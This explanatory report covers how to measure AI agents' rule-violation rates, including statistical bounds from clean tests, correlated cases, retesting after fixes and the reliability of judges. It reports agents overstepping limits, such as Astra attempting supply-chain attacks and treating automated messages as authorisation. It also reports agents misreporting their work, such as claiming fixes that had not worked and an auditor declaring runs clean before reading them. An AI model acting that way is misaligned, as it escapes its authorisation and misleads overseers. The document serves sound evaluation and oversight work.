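The analysts' rate was 0%. Putting the rules in the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse, so the average for the two models rose from 45% to 67% even though GPT-5.2 improved slightly. Three repetitions gave nearly the same overall results, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

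Two rules account for all 466 violations. The models proposed restoring a machine without approval 431 times and isolating one from the network without approval 35 times. Barbieri and colleagues also report a severity count, but it adds little because every active rule is classed as "hard".

The analysts' record of zero violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could hardly have scored anything else. The researchers had no logs showing who had approved what, so they inferred approval for the analysts' actions from the rules they used to translate recorded tasks into the catalogue. The analysts also never restored a machine in these cases.

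The models' violations exactly match the 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the models proposed but the analysts had not carried out. The study is good evidence that models propose restoring machines when experienced staff do not, but it cannot show whether people are better than models at obtaining approval first.

A program that deleted unapproved actions removed all 466 violations. Every plan kept its full overlap with the analysts' work because the analysts had taken none of the deleted actions.

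The remaining two rules have no violations, but for different reasons. One requires the plan to isolate a machine if the incident data show a particular sign that an attacker controls it remotely. None of the 200 incidents contained that sign, so the rule never applied. The other requires the plan to collect forensic evidence before restoring a machine. The models proposed 431 restorations and never put one ahead of collecting evidence. If each of those proposals counts as an applicable case, this zero is informative, because the models had hundreds of opportunities to break the rule. The violation counts alone don't show this difference, and Barbieri and colleagues describe both rules as inactive.

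### How a rule's wording changes its count

In the same study, a plan breaks the approval rule if it proposes a restricted action with no approval on record. But the models only draft plans, and a human analyst reviews each one before anything happens. If the rule instead forbade carrying out a restricted action without approval, the violation count across the 800 plans would have been zero instead of 466. The stricter wording makes sense for a centre that worries about busy analysts approving plausible plans without checking them properly, while a centre that trusts its reviewers might prefer the looser one.

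Four of Huang's rules raise a similar problem. Each requires the agent to run a particular check when the customer's phone has a particular fault. The program used the benchmark's record of the fault, which the agent could not see, to decide whether the rule applied. These four rules produced 307 of the 540 violations. Many of those 307 may reflect poor diagnosis more than disregard for the policy. If the rules applied only once the agent had found evidence of the fault, there would probably be fewer violations.

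A rule against acting without permission also has to state who can give permission, or two judges may count the same run differently. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested OpenAI's model in simulated cybersecurity challenges with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Astra often asked for permission to go beyond its task and then treated an automated message as authorisation.

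### Rules that nobody wrote down

Testers can only count violations of rules they have, however carefully they word them. In one of Huang's recordings, a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data. The agent looked this up twice, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. It had checked the usage, looked up the price and stayed below the limit of two gigabytes per sale, so, leaving aside the formatting rule, it broke none of the other nineteen rules. None of those nineteen forbids selling data to someone who doesn't need it.

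Huang then looked for a kind of failure that the twenty rules do not cover. In 123 of the 181 cases where the agent told a customer that a fault was fixed, it had not run a successful diagnostic since its last change. If an operator added a rule against this, the violation count would rise sharply even though the agent's behaviour had stayed the same. A vendor with a long list of rules and many violations may therefore know its product better than a competitor with a short list and no violations.

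AISI did not explicitly instruct its agents to avoid the open internet or not to deceive people. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A program that checked only whether the agents followed their written instructions could therefore have missed all 19 actions.

An explicit instruction helps but may not be enough, as Astra's simulated attacks on outside targets showed. Souly and colleagues found that Astra attempted complete supply-chain attacks, in which malicious code reaches a target through software it relies on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra frequently reasoned about the limits of its task and went ahead anyway. Souly and colleagues think some of this behaviour may have occurred because the model knew it was in a simulation, but they remain concerned.

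Failing a rule of this kind can matter more than a good average. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Compliance with published specifications

Some developers now publish long documents on how their models should behave, and each statement in them could have its own violation count. OpenAI's Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, as well as honesty, personality and style. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the document. Results for each section are more useful than one overall score, in which a lapse in style could count as much as a dangerous answer.

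An outside audit, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covered more companies, testing 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines. For each statement, the researchers generated prompts designed to bring up the situation it covers. This is a good way to find cases for rules that seldom apply, but the resulting rates don't show how often a model would break a rule in ordinary use.

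The researchers then had each developer's own model judge the answers, so a developer could hardly object that a competitor's model had misread its rules. They argue that a model should, at a minimum, consistently satisfy its developer's specification when that developer's own model is the judge. Ahmed and colleagues still found gaps between what the specifications required, how the models behaved and how the judges scored them. A gap may mean that the model broke the rule or that the judge misunderstood it.

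For many published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has run any tests. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, as an example. The card discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but does not clearly evaluate whether it stops to ask for clarification or approval when it should. A reader who finds no violations of that rule in the card cannot tell whether there were any cases where the rule applied.

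This also makes incidents harder to interpret. GovAI notes that when outsiders see a model break a published rule, they may not know whether the failure is isolated or part of a wider problem, and that evidence about the developer's overall record could help them decide.

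## How many clean tests make "no violations found" informative?

Suppose a vendor tells the mobile operator that the agent never restored the line in 40 test calls involving an ended contract. An agent that breaks the rule in 7% of such calls would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 40. The number of clean cases therefore limits how low a violation rate the vendor can claim.

### The zero-failure bound

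If an agent breaks a rule with probability p each time the rule applies, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n cases is (1 − p)^n. With 40 cases and p = 10%, this chance is only 1.5%, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. With p = 2%, it is 45%, so the same result is only weak evidence against a rate of 2%.

The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the 95% *upper bound*, which solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

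p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Independent clean cases | 95% upper bound | Violations per million applicable cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

An operator that handles a million calls about ended contracts could therefore test 2,995 cases, find nothing wrong, and still restore about 1,000 lines by mistake. The true number may be far lower, or zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound stays at zero when testers observe no harmful outputs.

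The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true violation rate is above 1%, 299 cases will reveal at least one violation at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what was known about the agent before the tests. The bound also assumes that the judge misses no violations and that the cases are a fair sample of the uses in question.

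A vendor can lower the bound by choosing a lower confidence level. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1.5% at 99% confidence, 1.0% at 95% and 0.8% at 90%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses 90%.

### How much should a clean result change someone's mind?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful answers, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, while one with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

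Suppose a buyer thinks a model's violation rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the buyer should be about 93% sure of the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would make the buyer only 56% sure of the lower one. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones. Seven of the eight public test sets in the study contain at least the 299 items needed for a 1% bound, but the largest has 2,100, which is too few for a 0.1% bound.

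Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more tests than showing that one model's harm rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that each model needs about 3,679 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the AdvBench prompt set, the chance is about 23%. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its new model's harm rate is below 1%, but not that the latest update lowered it.

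### When the tests do find violations

The same method works when tests find a few violations. Testers find the violation rate at which they would see that many violations or fewer only 5% of the time. This rate is the one-sided *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which uses exact binomial probabilities.

| Violations in 300 cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
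| 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 3.5% |

A test with one violation can still support a 1% bound, but it needs 473 cases in total instead of 299. With two violations, it needs 628.

Many evaluations instead use the standard "plus or minus" formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works well for large samples. For one violation in 300 cases, it gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.9%, little more than half the exact figure. With no violations, the margin of error is zero, so even 40 clean cases would seem to prove that the agent never breaks the rule. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such formulas usually make error bars far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items.

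The bootstrap, another popular method, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses it for violation rates based on three attempts per task, and groups models into tiers when their rates are too close to distinguish. This is sensible for rates well above zero, but clean results need the exact bound, because if a model has no violations, every new sample will also contain none and the bootstrap interval will run from 0% to 0%.

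These bounds concern the larger population in NIST's distinction, so a test-set claim doesn't need one.

### Repeated attempts and similar prompts

Test suites often contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. One rule in the telecom study allows at most one tool call per message. It applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. With n = 456, the formula gives a bound of 0.66%. But the 456 runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and an agent that follows a rule on one attempt will probably follow it on the next. Huang therefore also calculates the bound with n = 114, which gives 2.6%.

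The 2.6% upper limit holds however similar the four attempts at each task are, as long as the tasks are independent. It applies to the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts would break the rule, and the violation rate for single runs can't be higher than that share. The 0.66% figure is correct only if repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one.

The effective number of tests usually lies between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of cases by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get a rough effective sample size. Here m is the average number of cases in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 456 runs count as about 351, and if it is 0.5, they count as about 182.

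Prompts written from the same template cause the same problem. With 1,000 prompts from 40 templates and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 294. A vendor that reports a 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean prompts may therefore have evidence only for a bound of about 1%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula gives only an approximation, and recommends models that represent the correlation directly.

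Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every case has the same outcome. They have to borrow an estimate from elsewhere, perhaps from a similar rule that the agent sometimes broke, or assume the worst and count tasks or templates rather than individual cases.

Readers also need to know what the numerator and denominator represent. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Outsiders can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses.

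### Many rules at once

If the operator has twenty rules and 299 independent clean cases for each, it can be 95% confident that the violation rate for each rule, taken separately, is below 1%, but it can't claim 95% confidence that all twenty rates are below 1%.

Each of the twenty bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of those chances, 20 × 5% = 100%, so the separate bounds guarantee no confidence that all twenty are correct. Even if their errors were independent, the chance that all twenty are correct could be as low as 36%.

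The remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the rules, which leaves 0.25% for each. The number of clean cases needed for a 1% bound on each rule is then

n = ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 596.1, rounded up to 597

Doubling the number of cases is enough for twenty rules because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. A hundred rules would need 757 clean cases each.

One run can provide cases for several rules, so the operator doesn't need twenty separate suites. Rules that seldom apply need the most runs. Ended contracts came up in only 7% of the telecom runs, so collecting 597 cases from the same mix would take about 8,500 runs. Writing more tasks in which the contract has ended would take much less work.

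Even with joint confidence that each of twenty rules is violated in at most 1% of runs, up to 20% of runs could contain a violation if different rules fail in different runs. Reducing that total to 1% by bounding each rule separately would require a limit of 0.05% per rule and 11,980 clean cases for each.

An operator needs fewer runs if it only wants an upper bound on the share of runs in which the agent breaks any of the twenty rules. If 299 independent runs are all clean, the operator can be 95% confident that this share is below 1%. However, a rule that applied in only two of those runs could still have a very high violation rate when it applies.

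Choosing which rules to report after seeing the results can make the evidence look better than it is. Suppose an agent breaks each of twenty rules 1% of the time, and testers try 299 independent cases per rule. The chance that at least one rule shows no violations is 64%. A vendor that advertised only the rules with no violations would be presenting lucky results as compliance, so a buyer should ask for the results on every rule tested.

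### Fixing a failure and testing again

A developer that finds a violation should fix it and test the new version. But if it repeats this until the suite passes and reports only the last round, the result can be misleading. Suppose the fixes achieve nothing and the violation rate stays at 1%. With 299 new cases in each round, the agent has a 5% chance of passing any one round, a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 rounds, and a 90% chance of passing at least once in 45.

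Reusing the same cases is worse, because the developer has just changed the system to pass them. A clean second round shows that the fix worked on the known failures but provides little evidence about other cases.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studied this problem for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 1,000 required 4,602 demands in a row without a failure. One proposal was to fix any fault, treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This seemed cautious because it gave no credit for successes before the failure.

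Littlewood and Wright showed that it isn't always cautious, because it also ignores the bad news. A failure early in the test suggests that the software may be poor, or that the problem is hard to solve. Their calculation starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, and keeps both successes and failures in the record:

| Failures so far | Total demands needed, including failures |
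|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |

If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software needs another 5,635 clean demands, over a thousand more than the original test required. If it comes on the last demand, 2,033 more are enough. For the operator's looser target of 1% with 95% confidence, a violation in the 100th case would require another 373 clean cases instead of 299.

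Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter rule, which sets a target for the probability of getting through a given number of future demands without a failure. Under that rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the one before, even if the failure came at the end.

Neither rule gives credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. But neither accounts for the chance that a repair makes the system worse, which is a serious gap for language models. In the security operations study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the study's rules far more often once they were in its prompt.

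A developer can avoid most of these problems by choosing the number of cases in advance, setting aside some cases that nobody uses for repairs, and reporting every round of testing.

### Where testing runs out

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power reached the limits of this method decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that the most commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

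In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether developers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer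 to find and fixing them brings smaller improvements.

Their best-known result is that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. The same holds approximately for test cases. If every violation rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next m cases are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 2,995 clean tests, an agent has about a 50% chance of getting through the next 2,996 cases without a violation, but only a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million.

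Language models are easier to test in large numbers than reactors, but demonstrating very low violation rates is still impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would require about three billion clean cases, which would cost more than $5 billion at the price per agent run in the large evaluation by Kapoor and colleagues. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing of software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

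Most company rules don't need a one-in-a-billion guarantee. An operator might accept one wrongly restored line in a thousand, and it can show with a few thousand tests that it meets that limit. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

### Combining tests with what is already known

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system needs fewer tests. Bayesian statistics can include those reasons, but it normally requires a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people could justify one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

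For example, suppose that an inspection of the operator's code makes an assessor 90% sure that the violation rate is at most 0.01%, and that the assessor has no other opinion about it. The goal is 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.1%, where a bad system has the best chance of passing. After n independent clean cases, the assessor's confidence in the 0.1% limit is

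0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after 830 clean cases, while tests alone require 2,995. The reduction depends entirely on the initial 90%, so a vendor using this method has to justify that figure. As Littlewood and Strigini argue, very high confidence after a feasible number of tests requires very strong beliefs beforehand, and those beliefs need a scientific foundation.

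How much a clean series of tests shows also depends on whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that, under some prior beliefs, a very long series of successes must eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. One possible explanation is that a system that is not quite good enough could also produce a long clean series if the tests are strongly correlated.

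*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies worst-case reasoning directly to the probability that software will operate without failure in the future. That probability is closer to what an operator wants to know than a limit on the failure rate.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have also tried to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. A model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at the queries with the highest values.

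Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 queries elicits a harmful response 0.03% of the time, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time. The logarithm has halved, so the forecast is about 14% for 10,000 queries and about 37% for 100,000. Testers could therefore use a small test to predict a serious problem before they see any harmful responses.

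Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with evaluation sets of up to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of up to 90,000. For the most dangerous query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

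The forecast is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but it is not an upper bound. The method gives no margin of error and relies on the ten highest values in the sample, so an unusual sample can distort the forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, but real attackers change their methods.

Another approach divides a rare event into more common stages. If a run must pass through six stages to fail, and one in ten runs at each stage reaches the next, the failure probability is one in a million. Testers can estimate each step from a modest number of runs by starting new runs from the previous stage. *SCARCE* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks, using a model's internal representations to measure how close the model is to failing. Its estimates came within 3% of reference probabilities for two kinds of attack on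 Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens text for harmful content. The method depends on how well those representations separate normal behaviour from failure, and the paper excludes open-ended use in natural language.

*SCARCE* describes the statistical limit it calculates at each stage as an upper bound. Huang interprets the guarantee differently, as a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, which means the true probability is unlikely to be much lower than the estimate. Under that interpretation, the method gives a lower bound on the failure rate, but showing that failures are rare requires an upper bound. Huang also notes that the method doesn't work on finished recordings, because it requires new runs from the intermediate stages.

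*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating the probability of a rare event can hide real failures, while overestimating it causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time. The paper proposes a scoring method for comparing estimators on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Testers can also learn more from each test by choosing tests that unsafe models fail much more often than acceptable ones. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an expert attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if those prompts cause harm 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and half as often in an acceptable one. The whole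 campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the previous answers. To know how informative a failed campaign is, the tester must first try the same attack on a model known to have the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the flaws.

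## How reliable is the judge that counts the violations?

An upper bound calculated from clean tests assumes that the judge would have flagged any violation. Real judges miss some violations and flag some runs that contain none. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of violations that a judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean runs that it flags.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criteria it stands in for. They liken the criteria to an expert's ruling on whether a response violates stated policy, and call the judge an often highly imperfect substitute. A security officer wants to know how often the agent breaks the rule, which may differ a lot from how often the judge reports a violation.

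### Programs, people and language models

A program is the best judge when the rule concerns something that software records exactly. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents working together in simulated companies. In one company, several service agents could each compensate a customer within their own limits, but their combined payments had to stay below a cap. A program added up the payments in the ledger, so nobody could reasonably dispute its finding that the agents had exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

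Programs do much worse with free text. In another of these simulations, an assistant was not supposed to give employees restricted information. Three judges checked the same 90 runs:

| Judge | Runs with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Program searching for the exact restricted text | 32 (36%) |
| Program searching for a list of related phrases | 64 (71%) |
| Language model that had to quote its evidence | 70 (78%) |

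The exact search failed whenever the assistant paraphrased, for example by describing a confidential forecast as "18% unfavorable variance". The comparison doesn't show whether the language model's count is correct, because it treats the model's verdicts as the reference.

A checking program can also be too strict. *REALCLAWBENCH*, by Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), has 281 tasks reconstructed from employees' real sessions with a software agent. In one task, the agent must stop an error message from leaking access tokens. Some agents made the necessary change but left out a required confirmation message, so the program failed them.

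Human reviewers can recognise paraphrases and unexpected behaviour, and evaluators usually measure other judges against them. People can also agree on what a well-written rule requires. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that work from reusable instruction files. Three people read the instructions for 12 cases, and a majority agreed on the safe action in every case. But they didn't see what the agents had done, so the result is weak evidence of how well people find violations in long logs. Reading logs is also slow, and few organisations could pay people to read thousands of long runs.

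Language models can read free text at that scale, but their accuracy depends heavily on the evidence they receive. Lv and colleagues compared two language-model judges with human labels on their 281 tasks. One judge received the task, the scoring criteria and the agent's final output. The other also received summaries of the agent's tool use, data about the run and the results of the checking programs.

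| Compared with human labels | Final output only | With execution evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Violations missed | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| Unfinished tasks marked as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Finished tasks not marked as done | 64.9% | 12.3% |

The token-leak task helps explain the difference. Failed runs often ended with a plausible summary in which the agent claimed to have fixed the leak, even when it had also deleted functions that the file needed. Neither a judge nor a human reviewer could detect this from the summary alone. Part of the improvement probably comes from the checking programs' results, so the second column doesn't show what a language model could do with only the log. Even with all this evidence, the judge missed more than one violation in ten.

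### How errors distort a violation rate

The rate that a judge reports is a mixture of violations caught and false alarms:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the operator's agent breaks a rule in 0.5% of applicable cases, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. In 10,000 applicable cases, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
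| Violations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean cases | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The observed violation rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and only 45 of the 244 flags (18%) are real violations. Almost every case is clean, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of the judge's reliability when violations are rare. The judge's verdict is correct in 98% of cases, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct in 99.5%.

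Judge errors can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose both agents break a rule 5% of the time, and the judge's false positive rate is 1% for both. If the judge catches 90% of the first agent's violations but only 70% of the second's, perhaps because the second describes its actions more vaguely, the observed violation rates will be about 5.5% and 4.5%, and the second agent will look safer because the judge misses more of its violations.

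### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.5%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Testers estimate the TPR and FPR from a *calibration set*, a sample of runs that both the judge and human reviewers have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the result and a way to build the calibration set that narrows the interval.

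The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set and on the runs being measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, states this assumption. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a true positive rate of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs.

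*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testers can reuse a judge's calibration for another model only if the judge behaves the same way on both. This assumption can easily fail for safety rules, because a judge calibrated on blatant violations will probably miss more of the subtle ones. A vendor that calibrated its judge on last year's agent should therefore check it again on the new one.

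According to the same paper, the correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small. With a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, for example, the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

Low violation rates are hard to measure even with a good judge. Suppose the operator's 2% FPR estimate comes from 500 clean cases, ten of which the judge flagged. A 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%. With those two values, the formula gives corrected violation rates of 1.6% and less than zero, so the operator can't tell whether there is a serious problem or none.

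Calibrating the judge well enough to estimate the true violation rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 15,000 human-checked clean cases, even if the operator knew the TPR and the observed rate exactly. The operator could get the same precision without the judge by having people label about 3,000 randomly chosen cases.

Having people review the flags is usually better. In the example, they would read 244 cases and confirm 45 violations, so the FPR would no longer matter. Dividing 45 by the TPR of 90% gives an estimate of 50 violations.

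The operator still has to know the TPR, and spot checks of unflagged cases are an inefficient way to measure it when violations are this rare. Only five of the 9,756 unflagged cases contain a violation, so a random sample of 300 has about a one-in-seven chance of including any. Testers therefore need a separate set of known violations, which they can plant or collect from earlier failures.

### How missed violations weaken a clean result

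Suppose people review every flag in 299 independent cases and confirm no violations. With a perfect judge, this would give a 95% upper bound of 1%. If the judge catches only 70% of violations, the 1% limit applies to violations that it would catch, so the bound on all violations is

1% / 0.70 ≈ 1.4%

The operator would need 427 clean cases instead of 299 to get back to a 1% bound. The judge in *REALCLAWBENCH* caught almost exactly 70% of violations when it received only the final output, and 88.6% when it had execution evidence. The higher rate would give a bound of 1.1% with 299 clean cases.

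The 70% is an estimate. If the judge caught 35 of 50 known violations, its true TPR could plausibly be as low as 58%, which would make the bound 1.7%. This calculation combines two 95% confidence limits, so the operator can claim only 90% confidence in the result.

Dividing by an average TPR also hides any kind of violation that the judge never detects. A judge that searches for exact text will miss every paraphrased secret, so an agent that always paraphrases would have no recorded violations however many tests the operator ran.

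### When the evidence doesn't settle the question

A judge that must answer "violation" or "no violation" will have to guess when the log lacks the necessary evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, "inconclusive". Their program first looks for evidence of a violation, then for evidence of compliance, and returns the third verdict if it finds neither. These are the results for three of the six agents they tested:

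| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.8% | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% |

The agent with Opus 4.7 had the lowest unsafe rate of the six. But if all its inconclusive runs were violations, its rate would be 70.2%, the same as for GPT-5.5, which had the highest. If those runs were left out, its rate would be 54%. Marking a run inconclusive is more honest than forcing a guess, but a vendor that reports only the unsafe rate can make inconclusive runs look like compliance.

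Inconclusive runs aren't necessarily violations either. After the researchers clarified some of the instructions, the program classed four runs as inconclusive, although manual review found that the agents had avoided the unsafe action. The program checked for particular signs of compliance, such as the phrase "review-only".

Chen and colleagues repeated 16 cases with Sonnet 4.6 and found evidence of both violation and compliance in six. The unsafe rate was 37.5% when evidence of violation took priority, 18.8% when evidence of compliance did, and 0% when mixed cases counted as inconclusive.

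The researchers give evidence of a violation priority over evidence of compliance because the first usually came from the agent's actions, while the second often came from its wording. In one run, the agent wrote a suitable changelog but also saved the changes to the repository, a step its instructions reserved for another tool. The changelog doesn't undo that violation, so the researchers' choice is right whenever the evidence directly shows the breach.

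### Good reports from poor inspections

Ma and colleagues tested whether a detailed report with citations means that the judge examined a run carefully. They used 100 recorded runs, 44 of which contained a known failure. Four language models audited all 100, using a fixed report format that required evidence for each finding.

| Auditing model | Reports in valid format | Known failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
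| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 of 100 | 44 of 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 of 100 | 44 of 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 of 100 | 41 of 44 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 97 of 100 | 18 of 44 |

The logs show that Grok issued commands to inspect the runs, waited less than a second, and reported that nothing was wrong before the output arrived. Each model audited each run only once, and different software settings might have prevented this. But a buyer who saw only the 97 valid reports would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

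The format did make findings easier to check. With it, reviewers could trace the evidence for 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 81 findings to specific steps in the log. When the model wrote free text instead, they could do so for only 42 of 87, although it flagged almost as many known failures.

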